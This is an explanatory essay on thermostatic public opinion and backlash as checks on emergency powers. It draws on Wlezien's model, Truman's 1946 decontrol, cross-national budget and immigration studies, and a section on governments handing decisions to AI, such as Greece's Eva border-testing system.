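# Thermostatic public opinion and backlash as checks on crisis expansions of power

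## What would it mean for the public to reverse a crisis expansion?

Thermostatic public opinion is the tendency of people to want less of a government policy once they have more of it, and more once they have less. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien gave the idea its standard form in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). If people behave this way in emergencies, their opinion checks power, because a government that takes on extraordinary powers in a war or a pandemic will soon face a public that wants some of them gone. Scholars disagree about how well this check works. Governments can now also respond to an emergency by handing decisions to artificial intelligence, which adds a new aspect to the question.

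On 9 November 1946, four days after his party lost the midterm elections, President Harry Truman ended most American price and wage controls. He freed all wages and salaries and every price except those of sugar and rice, but kept rent controls (Truman Library, 1946). The controls dated from the Second World War. President Roosevelt created the Office of Price Administration in August 1941, and a law of January 1942 empowered it to limit prices and ration goods from shoes to petrol (Nuremberg Media, *US Congress Reinstates Office of Price Administration*, 2021). At its peak the office froze almost 90 per cent of retail food prices.

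Price control was a crisis expansion, meaning a power, programme or tool that a government adopts or enlarges because of an emergency. Its removal was a retrenchment, which can be complete or partial. This one was partial, as Truman kept rent control because housing was still "desperately short" and tenants could not bargain.

Backlash is organised, hostile political action against a policy, as distinct from a drift in opinion. Some scholars use the word more loosely. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik (2022) counts any change or attempted change in policy that "produces widely noticed resistance", whether from voters, spontaneous protests or elite-led campaigns. His examples include the protests against Covid-19 restrictions in some American states. The narrower meaning is more useful for working out causes because it separates organised action from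 opinion. Someone can tell a pollster that the restrictions have gone too far without organising against them, and a trade association can fight a policy that most people still support. Backlash does not always succeed, and Patashnik points out that existing programmes remain difficult to dismantle even in a polarised country.

### Four ways an expansion can end

The policy level, P, is how much of a policy is in force, such as the number of goods under price control or the share of decisions that machines make. The preferred level, P*, is how much of it the typical citizen wants. The relative preference, R, is P* minus P. People express it when they tell a pollster that the government should do more or do less.

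An expansion can end because the threat passes. War makes goods scarce, and people want the government to hold prices down. Once the shops fill up again, people want less price control, even if the controls have not changed, because their preferred level (the thermostat's setting) has fallen. Wlezien's own example was the Cold War, in which he expected Americans to want more defence spending as the Soviet threat grew and less as it receded.

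People can also react to the expansion itself. Even if the danger and the level of government action they prefer stay the same, their demand for more action weakens as the government does more. This is the thermostatic response. It begins before the government has gone too far. People who wanted a great deal more defence spending want only a little more after a large increase, and they want less if the government overshoots. *The Public Is a Thermostat*, a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, describes the public's signal as "too cold" when it wants more and "too hot" when it wants less. Someone who consistently favours moderate price control will ask for more of it when there is none, and for less when controls extend to goods such as shoes.

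Organised opponents can also press for repeal. Commodity producers and retailers lobbied hard against the Office of Price Administration in 1946. The outcome depends on whether those who lose from a policy have both a motive and the means to mobilise, and Patashnik lists costs that fall on a concentrated group among the usual motives. The typical citizen may be on the other side, or may not care. But this kind of repeal is not entirely separate from public opinion, because campaigners recruit the public and politicians pick up existing grievances. Patashnik's research suggests that backlashes are "rarely wholly organic or completely contrived".

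Lastly, a measure can lapse. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and a programme without one can still run out of money. A measure can lapse because lawmakers fail to act or agree, even if nobody has changed their mind. The lapse may also be temporary. Truman (1946), in his *Radio Address to the Nation on Price Controls*, told Americans on 29 June that he had vetoed the bill extending the price control law. The controls lapsed, food prices rose 14 per cent in less than a month, and Congress brought the controls back in July.

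### Why the cause matters

Only one of these endings, a public reaction to the expansion itself, is thermostatic. The others can produce the same cutback in power, and even the same poll results, without that reaction.

Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100, people want price control at 20 in peacetime, and it is at 20. War raises the preferred level to 80, so the relative preference is plus 60. The government then raises control to 90, and the relative preference falls to minus 10. The war continues and the preferred level is still 80, so this whole 70-point fall is thermostatic. When peace comes, the preferred level drops to 30. With control still at 90, the relative preference falls another 50 points, to minus 60, but none of this second fall is thermostatic. A poll that asked only whether people wanted more or less control would record both falls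 as a single decline.

Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) note in *What moves (spending) mood?* that surveys almost never ask people for their preferred level of a policy, so researchers have to estimate it from stand-ins such as unemployment or consumer confidence. Between 1973 and 2019, changes in preferred levels and reactions to total social spending contributed about equally to the shared movement in American opinion on education, health, welfare and the environment. But these are mostly routine budgets, and an emergency can shift preferred levels much faster than a business cycle does.

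How well the public can check power in the next emergency depends on why emergency powers ended in the last one. If powers end only because threats end, public opinion gives no protection while an emergency lasts, and some emergencies, such as a campaign against terrorism, may have no clear end. A thermostatic public would push back during the danger, and push harder the further the government went. Organised repeal protects those who can organise. Price control burdened firms with money and lobbyists, but a measure whose burden is spread thinly over millions of people, or falls heavily on a few unpopular ones, may never meet such well-resourced opponents. A sunset clause helps only if legislators write one while they are alarmed and later refuse to renew it.

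One case falls between the categories. If a lockdown reduces infections and people then want less lockdown, their preferred level of restriction has fallen because the threat has receded. The change is therefore not thermostatic in Wlezien's sense, even though the policy caused it. The difference would show if the government lifted the lockdown and infections returned, because people whose preferred level had followed the threat would want restrictions again.

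Truman's statement shows how hard the causes can be to separate. He observed that many shortages had disappeared, which counts as the passing of the threat. He also conceded that price control had "lost the popular support needed to make it work", and complained that some sellers were holding back goods to force decontrol. Above all, he blamed Congress for giving him an unworkable law. His party had just lost an election, so he had good reason to prefer that explanation. The order he signed the same day, *Removing Wage and Salary Controls Adopted Pursuant to the Stabilization Act* (1946), includes none of these explanations and refers only to "an orderly transition from war to a peace-time economy".

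Truman's decision to end price controls followed the 1946 election, but the result may not have caused it. Within days, The Press' *Decontrol in U.S.A* (1946), a New Zealand newspaper article, argued that the election might have hastened the end a little, but that price control had been decaying since the end of the war or earlier and that the decision could well have been the same had the vote gone the other way. The dates support at least part of this, because Truman had freed meat from control and ordered faster decontrol of other goods on 14 October, three weeks before the vote. The election result therefore can't have started the process, though fear of the election could have.

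The rival expectation is a ratchet, in which government keeps part of what it gains in each crisis. The economist Robert Higgs, writing for Econlib, holds that governments reversed much but not all of their wartime growth when the wars ended, so each episode left them permanently larger. In Reason he adds that precedents from one crisis reappear in later ones, sometimes decades afterwards, and that people who regretted hasty measures found reversing them "diabolically difficult".

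### Handing decisions to AI

AI delegation means handing to an AI system decisions that people used to make. Greece did this in the summer of 2020, when it reopened its borders to tourists without enough Covid-19 tests for all of them. The government let a system nicknamed Eva choose whom to test. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Eva's designers, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how the system worked at all 40 points of entry. Each household filled in a form at least a day before arrival. Eva sorted travellers into types by features such as country, age and gender, estimated from recent test results how common infection was in each type, and picked the people to test. It favoured the types with the most infection but reserved some tests for types with little recent data, so that a sudden outbreak would not be missed. In the peak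 season it processed about 42,000 forms a day, and border staff tested about one arriving household in six.

Eva's estimates also informed recommendations about which countries to "grey-list", which meant requiring their travellers to test negative before departure. Officials made the final choice themselves because the government wanted to be able to weigh other considerations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a basic distinction between responsibility for recommending an action and responsibility for executing it, and says that permission to act directly can remove the opportunity for review beforehand. This distinction is less firm in practice. A reviewer who lacks the time, the information or the practical ability to refuse offers little protection, so a machine can effectively make a decision even when a person still has to sign it off.

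Two kinds of reversibility matter here, and Eva had them to different degrees. The first is whether the effects of a single decision can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives drafting an email as an example of a reversible action and sending it as an irreversible one. Some of Eva's choices were irreversible in this sense, because an infected traveller it passed over had already entered the country. The second is whether the arrangement as a whole can be undone. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, requires that managers be able to give delegated work back to people "without friction or stigma".

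Greece could have done that. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, explains that medical staff carried out the tests throughout, and that the government had originally planned to test arrivals at random, which needed no information system. But by their estimate, random testing would have caught only 54 per cent of the infected travellers whom Eva caught in the peak season. Greece never had to accept that loss, because Eva stopped on 30 October 2020, when the tourist season ended and the country returned to lockdown.

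Every way of ending a crisis expansion assumes that someone can take the work back. When Truman lifted price control, American sellers already knew how to set prices, but people who have delegated a task for years may have lost the skill. Tomašev and colleagues warn that staff who no longer do the routine work become worse at handling hard cases and may end up unable to judge the results at all. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a society that has fully delegated a capability to AI, and then loses the AI, cannot recover the capability through policy alone. This result is not drawn from the history of any real society. In the same model, continuing to do a fifth of the tasks without AI is a fairly undemanding precaution.

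Skill is only part of the problem. *HAIF* describes organisations under productivity pressure as ratcheting delegation upward, so the amount of work to take back may keep growing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that citizens could also lose influence over government. Governments heed voters partly because they depend on people's labour and taxes, and a state that drew most of its revenue from AI profits would have less reason to listen. In the shorthand above, the relative preference could be deeply negative without changing the policy level. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, though their argument rests on incentives and not on a case that has already occurred.

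The point of no easy return is the time after which undoing a delegation is a greater burden than those in charge will accept. Eva never reached it in its twelve weeks of work. When a delegation does reach it, the timing of public opposition matters as much as its strength, because people who object a year too late may be just as numerous and angry but find nobody in office willing to reverse the delegation.

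## How does Wlezien's thermostatic model work, and what did it find?

The thermostatic model starts with a ranking of citizens by how much of a policy they want. The amount that the person in the middle wants is the preferred level, P*. Wlezien assumed only that some people want more than others. He thought it would "border on the absurd" to suppose that they have a specific defence budget in mind.

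As an equation, the relative preference (the wish for more) is:

R = P* − P

Wlezien tested the model on changes from one year to the next. With Δ standing for "change in", the equation becomes:

ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

A shift in R lasts until something reverses it. If Congress raises the defence budget once and keeps it at the new level, public support for further increases drops once and stays lower.

### How polls measure the wish for more

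Since 1973 the General Social Survey, an American poll, has asked whether the country is spending "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on defence and other purposes. Respondents compare their ideal level with current spending, so their answers measure R, not P*. Someone whose ideal budget is $300 billion will answer "too little" when the budget is $250 billion, "about right" at $300 billion and "too much" at $350 billion, even though her ideal hasn't changed.

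Between a quarter and a half of respondents chose the middle answer, depending on the year and the programme, so the typical citizen's answer often seemed not to change. Wlezien got round this by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", which he called net support. If 40 per cent say too little and 15 per cent too much, net support is plus 25. If the split after a budget increase is 30 to 25, net support falls 20 points to plus 5, which is the kind of change the model is meant to explain.

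These answers do not measure how much people want in absolute terms. Soroka (2017), in *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy*, a lecture drawing on his collaboration with Wlezien, gives the example of American welfare spending. Judged by net support alone, Americans seemed to want no more welfare spending than they had wanted 40 years earlier. Once Soroka removed the effect of actual spending from the answers, the estimated preferred level had risen. Actual spending had risen too, so the gap between the two hardly changed.

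Net support is in percentage points and budgets are in dollars, so Wlezien could not check whether R exactly equalled P* minus P. He estimated a looser equation:

ΔR = a + b₁ΔP* + b₂ΔP + error

Here a is a constant, and a measurable proxy, such as fear of a foreign enemy, replaces the preferred level. The thermostatic model predicts that b₂ is negative, so more policy reduces demand for further policy. A positive b₂ would indicate self-reinforcing feedback, in which a policy raises support for itself.

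### The other half of the loop

A thermostat is useless if nobody has connected it to a boiler. For public opinion to check a government, politicians have to act on the wish for more or less. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper that they later expanded into a book, write this second half as:

ΔP (this year) = c + d × R (last year) + other causes

The other causes include the party in power and the size of the public debt. The model includes a one-year delay because governments settle most of a budget during the year before it takes effect. If d is positive, spending rises after the public has asked for more and falls after it has asked for less. Soroka and Wlezien also give a version that multiplies R by the issue's salience, measured from 0 to 1. When salience is zero, politicians do not respond to R, however large it is.

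The two halves of the model depend on each other. Soroka and Wlezien (2009) argue in *The Thermostatic Model* that if the public did not notice what governments did, its stated preferences would be of little use even to politicians who wanted to follow them. A minister could not learn what to do next from a demand for more defence spending that stayed the same whether the budget doubled or halved. Wlezien (1996) studied both halves together for American defence spending in *Dynamics of Representation*, and by his and Soroka's later account, defence budgets did tend to follow opinion.

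### The first test: American budgets, 1977–91

Wlezien's 1995 article examines how the public responds to policy, which is half of the feedback loop between opinion and policy. For defence, he had 15 observations, one for each year from 1977 to 1991. For social spending, he pooled five programmes (big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare) over the same years, giving 75 observations. He measured policy by the percentage change in inflation-adjusted appropriations, the sums that Congress authorises.

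He also needed stand-ins for the preferred level. For defence he used the percentage of Americans who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it. For the social programmes he used people's expectations about business conditions over the next five years, because earlier research had found that Americans favour more social spending when they are optimistic about the economy.

Each 1 per cent rise in defence appropriations cut net support for more spending by 2.70 points, with the Soviet threat held constant. The model accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in yearly opinion change.

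The public reacted far less to social spending than to defence spending. When Wlezien matched each programme with its own budget, he found no reliable reaction for cities, education, the environment or health, and a modest one for welfare. He found a reliable effect across all five only when he replaced the separate budgets with total social appropriations. A 1 per cent rise in that total cut net support by 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the figure for defence.

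Wlezien's explanation is that people can react only to what they hear about. The defence budget gets plenty of news coverage and the environment budget gets little, but many people will have picked up that President Reagan was cutting "social programs" in general. In support of this, better-educated Americans reacted more strongly than others to social appropriations, as one would expect if the information were hard to come by, whereas people at every level of education reacted to defence. He found no reliable reaction to spending on foreign aid or space exploration.

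Wlezien checked whether people were reacting to something cruder than the budget, such as having a Republican in the White House, and found that the president's party did not explain the result. People responded to the size of spending changes, not just their direction. He also considered whether Congress might instead be voting more money because the public wanted it. That would make spending and net support rise together, the opposite of what he found, so it would tend to hide a thermostatic response.

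Public opinion on defence spending moved quickly. The General Social Survey is conducted between February and April, but most of the reaction it recorded had already appeared in a Roper poll the previous December, soon after Congress settled the budget. People were responding to the budget decision, since little of the money had yet been spent. Wlezien found no separate reaction to actual spending or to the amounts presidents requested. Averaging a whole year's polls together would hide most of this quick reaction.

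When the Soviet threat raised the public's preferred level of defence spending, net support for social programmes fell, but a change in the preferred level of social spending had no matching effect on support for defence spending. A security crisis can therefore reduce public support for other things the government does, even when those things have not changed.

### How a threat can hide the reaction

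Wlezien's estimates for defence make it possible to work through an example. In a given year the model predicts that:

change in net support = 11.53 − 2.70 × (% rise in appropriations) + 0.66 × (rise in dislike of the Soviet Union this year) + 0.60 × (rise in dislike last year)

If Congress raises appropriations by 10 per cent in a calm year, net support changes by 11.53 − 27.00, a fall of about 15.5 points. If dislike of the Soviet Union also rises by 20 points, that adds 13.2 points, and net support falls by only about 2.3. The model's typical error in a single year was almost 7 points, so anyone watching the polls would see no reaction.

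The constant, 11.53, means that Americans wanted somewhat more defence spending each year even when nothing else had changed. Growth in appropriations of about 4.3 per cent (11.53 divided by 2.70) was just enough to satisfy them. Suppose that appropriations grow by 4.3 per cent a year for the next three years, and that the extra hostility towards the Soviet Union disappears in the third year.

| Year | Rise in appropriations | Dislike of the Soviet Union | Change in net support | Total change since the start |
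|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | up 20 points | −2.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | 4.3% | no change | +12.0 | +9.7 |
| 3 | 4.3% | down 20 points | −13.2 | −3.5 |
| 4 | 4.3% | no change | −12.0 | −15.5 |

In the second year, the public seems pleased with the build-up and wants more of it. Two years later, net support is 15.5 points below where it started. The same increase would have caused an identical fall immediately in a calm year, so the threat only delayed the visible reaction.

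Net support drops by 25 points in years three and four, while the budget grows at its ordinary pace. The fading threat causes the whole drop. The thermostatic effect is the 15.5 points by which net support ends up below its starting level, which a researcher could not see without readings from before the crisis.

### How far to trust fifteen observations

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the defence result, even though fifteen observations are few for an equation with four estimated numbers. The margin of error around the 2.70 runs from roughly 1.9 to 3.5, well above zero. The figure was 2.46 when Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases, and 2.26 when he added three earlier years.

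A more serious worry is that the period covers only one sequence of events, in which defence budgets soared at the start of the 1980s, relations with Moscow were bad and then improved, and the Cold War ended. Anything else that followed the same course could distort the estimates. The measure of threat is also rough, since people can dislike a country without fearing it. Much of the model's fit depends on this measure, and without it, changes in appropriations account for only about a third of the variation in opinion.

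Soroka and Wlezien later re-estimated the American defence equation with 26 years of data. The reaction was again negative and statistically solid, but a 1 per cent rise in appropriations cut net support by only about 0.7 points in the first year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later equation relates the level of opinion to the level of spending and lets part of the effect build up over time. The direction of the effect still looks much more secure than its size. The 15.5 points in the worked example are best read as an illustration of how the model behaves, not a forecast for a future crisis.

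### What a thermostat corrects

A thermostat switches the heating off when the room reaches the chosen temperature, whatever the temperature was the night before. Similarly, Wlezien's model implies that the public stops asking for less once policy has come down to the level people now prefer, even if policy started out lower.

In the invented price control example, the public's preferred level was 20 before the war and 30 after it, and the government had raised control to 90. A public that behaved exactly as the model says would press for cuts until control fell to 30, and then stop. The country would keep 50% more control than it had before the war, with the public's approval. If the government had stopped at 25, people would have wanted more. The model therefore predicts that public pressure will correct an overshoot, but will return control to its pre-crisis level only if the preferred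 level also returns there.

The thermostat is therefore easier to reconcile with Higgs's ratchet than it first appears. If each crisis leaves people a little more willing to accept government action, they can react thermostatically every time while the state still grows from one crisis to the next. To tell whether a lasting increase went beyond what the public wanted or matched it, one would have to know how the public's preferred level changed.

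A further difficulty is that governments can sometimes wait for public preferences to catch up with excessive spending. Wlezien's constants imply that the appropriations Americans wanted grew by about 4 per cent a year for defence and 8 per cent for social programmes, after inflation and with other influences held fixed. Both rates were faster than economic growth. If the defence figure held over a longer period, a budget frozen 20 per cent above the preferred level would stop being excessive in a little over four years without any cuts.

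### Three countries and the speed of correction

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien compared the United States with Britain and Canada, using the same kind of question in each. They had 26 years of American data, 18 of British and 14 to 18 of Canadian, mostly from the late 1970s to about 2000. They measured money spent instead of money authorised to make the budgets comparable.

In the United States, higher spending on defence and in each of the five domestic areas was associated with less public demand for more. But when Soroka and Wlezien separated changes shared by all social spending from those specific to each programme, they found that Americans responded specifically to spending on welfare, and probably health. On education and the environment, they responded to the general direction of social spending, much as in the 1995 study. The British responded specifically to spending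 on defence, health and education. Canadians responded mostly to the general direction, except on welfare, and their response on defence appeared only when the researchers left a time trend out of the equation.

Soroka and Wlezien attribute these differences to federalism. Britain was highly centralised, so voters could see who was spending what, while in Canada the provinces and the federal government share responsibility for most social programmes. Three countries are too few to confirm this explanation, since they differ in many other ways, but a wider analysis that Soroka reports points in the same direction. Across 13 countries, a spending increase worth 1 per cent of national income cut net support for spending by 2.33 points where power was centralised and by a negligible 0.17 where it was widely shared.

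Politicians responded to public opinion most in the United States, where spending followed opinion in every area except big cities. The defence result was somewhat fragile. It disappeared when Soroka and Wlezien controlled for the public debt, but held up under the same control when they measured appropriations. British governments followed opinion on defence, health and domestic spending as a whole, but not in other areas. The researchers had expected this in a system where the cabinet dominates parliament.

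Combining the two halves gives an estimate of how fast the system corrects itself. In the United States, a one-point rise in the public's preference for more domestic spending led the government to spend about $1.4 billion more the following year. Each extra billion then lowered that preference by about 0.22 points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of about 0.31 of the original point in a year. Half of the point is gone after two years, and about a sixth remains after five. The British system corrected itself at nearly the same speed, but in Canada it took seven years for half of the point to disappear.

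These speeds are slow by the standards of an emergency, and the yearly adjustments are small. A large swing in net support, of about 22 points, moved the defence budget by 3 to 4 per cent in both Britain and the United States. If a government raised a budget by a third in a crisis, public disapproval on that scale would take many years to bring it back down by itself. This assumes that politicians cut as readily as they add, which may not be true once a programme has staff, contractors and beneficiaries.

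### Where the public gets its information

Wlezien's theory requires the public to react to appropriations bills, which few people read. He assumed that the news media carried the information, but for years he had not shown that they did.

Neuner, Soroka and Wlezien (2019), in *Mass Media as a Source of Public Responsiveness*, tested each link in the chain for American defence spending. They collected 602,168 articles about defence that the New York Times and the Washington Post published between 1980 and 2015. A computer program picked out sentences that contained both a word about spending and a word about direction, such as "more" or "less". The researchers then subtracted the downward mentions from the upward ones to get a score for each year. The score matched the direction of the actual budget change in 29 of the 36 years.

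They then showed some of the articles to about 1,350 people online, who could generally tell which way spending was going. In national election surveys from 1982 to 1992, interviewers had asked people what they thought the government was doing about defence spending. These perceptions followed the accumulated news coverage. The effect was strong among people who read and watched a lot of news, and indistinguishable from zero among those who followed very little. People who believed that spending was rising wanted less of an increase, though this effect was modest and many other things shaped what people wanted.

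Neuner and colleagues found that news coverage matching real spending reduced public demand for more spending, while the rest of the coverage increased it. They suggest that this other coverage reflects things like threats to national security. Crisis coverage could therefore push opinion in both directions at once, by reporting both that the government is doing more and reasons why it should. In a simulation of the 1980s, they estimated that American support for defence increases would have fallen sooner if coverage had tracked the budget more accurately.

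Soroka and Wlezien later extended the work to 17 newspapers, six television stations and five policy areas. In *Media coverage isn't as bad as you might think*, Soroka and Wlezien (2022) wrote that coverage of defence, welfare and health was often "quite accurate". In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), they said that the chain from policy to news to opinion held in those three areas but not in education or the environment.

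They were surprised that people seemed to respond to years of accumulated coverage and not only to the latest news, which introduces a lag. This is hard to reconcile with the 1995 finding that most of the reaction to a defence budget had appeared by December. Both could be true if people notice a big decision quickly but form their sense of the overall level slowly. The difference matters a good deal for emergency powers, because a measure might last only a few months.

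The research on news coverage also suggests when the thermostat will fail. Soroka describes a comparison of 27 countries in which people reacted less to the level of spending on welfare, health and pensions where the government restricted the press. A comparison at one point in time cannot prove that the restrictions caused this, but the result is what one would expect if people learn about policy from the news. A government that censors reporting in an emergency, or keeps a new power secret, may deprive people of the information they need to object.

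### Immigration in thirteen countries

Almost all of this evidence concerns budgets, which are easier to measure than rules because they come as a single number each year. Many emergency powers are rules. Immigration policy is a useful test because it also works through rules. *Immigration as a thermostat* covers 13 West European countries between 1980 and 2017 and combines 2,461 survey results into a yearly index of how restrictive opinion was in each country. It measures policy by the number of asylum seekers arriving each year per thousand inhabitants.

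As expected, opinion became more restrictive after more asylum seekers arrived, but the effect was tiny and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ten more asylum seekers per thousand people would have shifted opinion by about 1 per cent, and the average inflow was only 1.2 per thousand. People reacted more clearly to the overall rate of immigration, much of which national governments in Europe do not control. Politicians responded more reliably to public opinion, with fewer asylum seekers arriving the year after opinion became more restrictive.

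*Immigration as a thermostat* concludes that the thermostat exists but is lopsided. The weak public reaction may partly reflect the measurements. The number of people seeking asylum is a poor measure of what a government has decided, because it depends on wars abroad as well as on how welcoming a country is. The immigration opinion index includes questions about such things as marriage with foreigners, and people's answers to those need not change when the government tightens or relaxes its rules. The spending polls work because they ask people to compare what they want with what they have, which much of the index does not do.

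## When does the public fail to react, or its reaction fail to change policy?

In the European immigration data, the public barely reacted to policy, although politicians did respond to public opinion. In other cases, the public plainly wants less of a policy, but the government keeps it. Either failure can leave an emergency power in place.

### What people notice and care about

Even when people have heard of a policy, they will do little about it if they think it unimportant. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argues that researchers confuse how much an issue matters to people with how far they are from getting what they want on it. In the model he uses, a voter's support for a president falls as this sum rises:

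weight₁ × distance₁ + weight₂ × distance₂ + …

Each distance is the gap between what the voter wants on an issue and what the president does. The weights, which add up to 1, measure how important each issue is to that voter.

Suppose a voter thinks emergency police powers go 40 points too far on some scale, but gives the issue a weight of only 0.05. That adds 2 to the voter's weighted sum of disagreements with the president. A 10-point disagreement about the economy, with a weight of 0.5, adds 5. A president seeking this voter's support would work on the economy first and could leave the police powers alone.

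Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. Wlezien objects that the answers depend heavily on how bad things are. Between 1973 and 2000, more Americans named foreign affairs when dislike of Russia was high, and more named the economy when it was weak. Fewer people can also name an issue because another has got worse. So an emergency power may disappear from these polls while people still object to it and would hold it against a politician.

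He also notes that people can think the defence budget is too big, but that it is hard to imagine them complaining that national security is too strong. If they judge an emergency measure by how safe it seems to make them, and not by how far it goes, they may never come to want less of it.

### Parties as a shortcut

Most people pay little attention to policy, so it is surprising that the thermostatic model works. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, suggest that Americans can react to policy without following budgets, because they know who the president is and roughly what each party stands for. They assume that government is growing under a Democrat, and they begin to want less of it. They assume the reverse under a Republican, except on defence, where Republicans spend more. The researchers call this the implied thermostat.

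In an earlier working paper, *Beyond the Thermostat*, the same team (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues) showed that this could make opinion swing even if nobody changed their mind. They imagine an electorate split into three equal groups: one wants more government than even the Democrats provide, one wants less than even the Republicans provide, and one is in between. With a Democrat in office, a third of voters ask for more government. When a Republican takes over and cuts back, the middle group asks for more too, raising the share to two thirds.

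The shortcut works only where the parties disagree so regularly that even inattentive people know it. The researchers therefore expected no such swings on issues where the parties offer similar policies, and a steady trend on a few cultural issues, where social movements and new generations are changing what people want. To test this, they built yearly measures of American opinion from 364 survey questions, asked 7,693 times in all, and calculated whether opinion on each issue tended to move away from the president's party.

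| Kind of issue | Examples | Issues tested | Movement away from the president's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties regularly disagree | Taxation, health, defence | 21 | 20 issues, 11 of them reliably |
| Parties rarely or only briefly disagree | Crime prevention, Social Security, space | 10 | 4 issues, none reliably |
| Long-term cultural change | Equality for Black Americans, women and gay people | 3 | None reliably; opinion became steadily more liberal |

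Most shifts in opinion were small. On health, opinion moved away from the president's party by about half a point a year, or 4 points over two terms. The largest shift was on defence, at 2.4 points a year.

Researchers disagree about why people sometimes fail to react. Soroka and Wlezien expect no reaction on issues that people care little about. Coggins and colleagues reply that Americans care a good deal about crime and Social Security, and that opinion on them doesn't swing because the parties offer no clear choice. Their case is weaker because they compared opinion with the president's party and not with policy. If people reacted to every change in crime policy, whichever party made it, this method would not detect the reaction. Coggins and colleagues also sorted the issues by judgement, and they regard the results more as illustrations than as formal tests.

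Van Hauwaert and colleagues tested the shortcut against the original model, using American social spending between 1976 and 2019, and found support for both. With spending and the economy held constant, net support for more spending was about 3 points lower under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. People also reacted to total spending, and accounting for the president's party weakened that reaction only slightly. By their estimates, a Democratic president reduced the demand for spending about as much as an extra $146 billion a year in spending did, in 2012 prices. Wlezien had found no such party effect in the data up to 1991, so Americans may have come to rely on the shortcut more since then. Education was an exception, with no reliable reaction to either spending or party.

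The shortcut can mislead people. Atkinson and colleagues give the example of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. Its central requirement, that individuals have insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the law as a whole resembled a Republican governor's scheme in Massachusetts. People still saw it as decidedly liberal because Democrats had championed and passed it. By the same logic, a change of president could ease worries about an emergency power that the new president has quietly kept.

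Governments often adopt crisis measures with the support of both main parties. When they do, voters can't infer from the party in office whether a measure is growing or shrinking. They have to notice the measure itself, which is harder and is an ability assumed in the original thermostatic model.

Higgs's ratchet is compatible with a thermostatic public if crises permanently raise the level of government power that people prefer. On the cultural issues, the public's preferred level of policy has moved by roughly four to seven points a decade. Coggins and colleagues list war, depression and social movements as events that could cause such a change, and they expect it to last because a new party in power gives people no reason to change back. However, their evidence is about attitudes to equality, not emergency powers.

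### Does the public defend democracy when it shrinks?

If public opinion guards against concentrated power, people should want more democracy when they have less of it. The political scientist Christopher Claassen tested this in 2020, using surveys from more than 100 countries over up to 30 years. He found that support for democracy fell after a country became more democratic and rose after it became less so. People were reacting to changes in the courts, legislatures and individual rights that restrain a government, not to changes in elections. In Venezuela, support for democracy rose as President Hugo Chávez dismantled democratic institutions.

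Increases in democracy reduced public support for it only slightly. In a correction to *In the Mood for Democracy?*, Claassen (2023) estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy lowered support by about 0.06 standard deviations at once, and by about 0.1 in total over the next few years.

Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, showed that the result depends on how researchers interpret the survey answers. Claassen had to count every answer as either support for democracy or a lack of it. Calling democracy "fairly good" could be counted either way. Someone who refuses to answer might dislike democracy, or might live under a dictatorship and be afraid to say they like it. Hu and colleagues identified four reasonable ways of handling lukewarm answers and four ways of handling missing ones, and repeated the main analysis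 with all 16 combinations. None showed a statistically reliable decline in support for democracy after a country became more democratic. Eleven showed a reliable rise within three decades, as one would expect if people learn to value democracy by living in one.

Tai, Hu and Solt (2022), in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, had already identified a separate problem with Claassen's analysis, which treated estimates of public support for democracy as exact although they have a margin of error. Once the three researchers allowed for that error, the thermostatic effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and it remained so when they added a third more survey data. Another of Claassen's findings, that public support helps democracy survive, disappeared in the same way, leaving no reliable evidence for either half of the feedback loop.

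Claassen's correction fixed two errors his critics had found in the survey data, and his estimates barely changed. The correction does not address the wider choice of coding rules or the margin of error, and his critics are more convincing on both. But they have shown only that this evidence can't establish that people react, not that people fail to react.

The survey questions may also be unsuited to the purpose. Many of them don't measure whether people want more or less democracy, but ask, for example, whether democracy is better than rule by a strong leader. Much of the immigration index has the same problem.

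Tai and colleagues think that elite decisions may explain sudden gains and losses of democracy better than public opinion does. They also point to growing evidence that many Americans excuse serious breaches of democracy when other loyalties, such as party, matter more to them. A government that sidelines parliament or the courts in an emergency might provoke a public reaction, but there is no good evidence that the reaction would be large enough to restore their powers.

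Even if Claassen were right, thermostatic opinion would be an unreliable check, because public support for courts and rights would rise when a government took them away and fall once the public had them back.

### Programmes that build their own support

A policy can also give people reasons to defend it. Some receive its payments, others work for it or sell it equipment, and many arrange their lives expecting it to continue. If this raises the public's preferred level of the policy faster than the policy grows, the feedback is self-reinforcing.

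Social Security, the American public pension system, began in 1935, during the Depression. Coggins and colleagues recount that Republicans once opposed it, but that it became so popular that they gave up and began promising to protect it better. The programme thus lost its main political opponents. If people rely on party conflict to tell them where policy is heading, they also lost that guide.

Self-reinforcement is harder to separate from the thermostat in the case of the Affordable Care Act. The law's main insurance provisions took effect in 2014, and about 20 million people had gained cover by 2016. Yet Americans remained divided, with more disliking the law than liking it in most polls. In November 2016, Republicans won the presidency and kept both houses of Congress after promising to repeal it. The share of Americans with a favourable view then rose from a little over 40 per cent around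 the election to a little over 50 per cent by the following summer, according to polls by KFF, a health research organisation.

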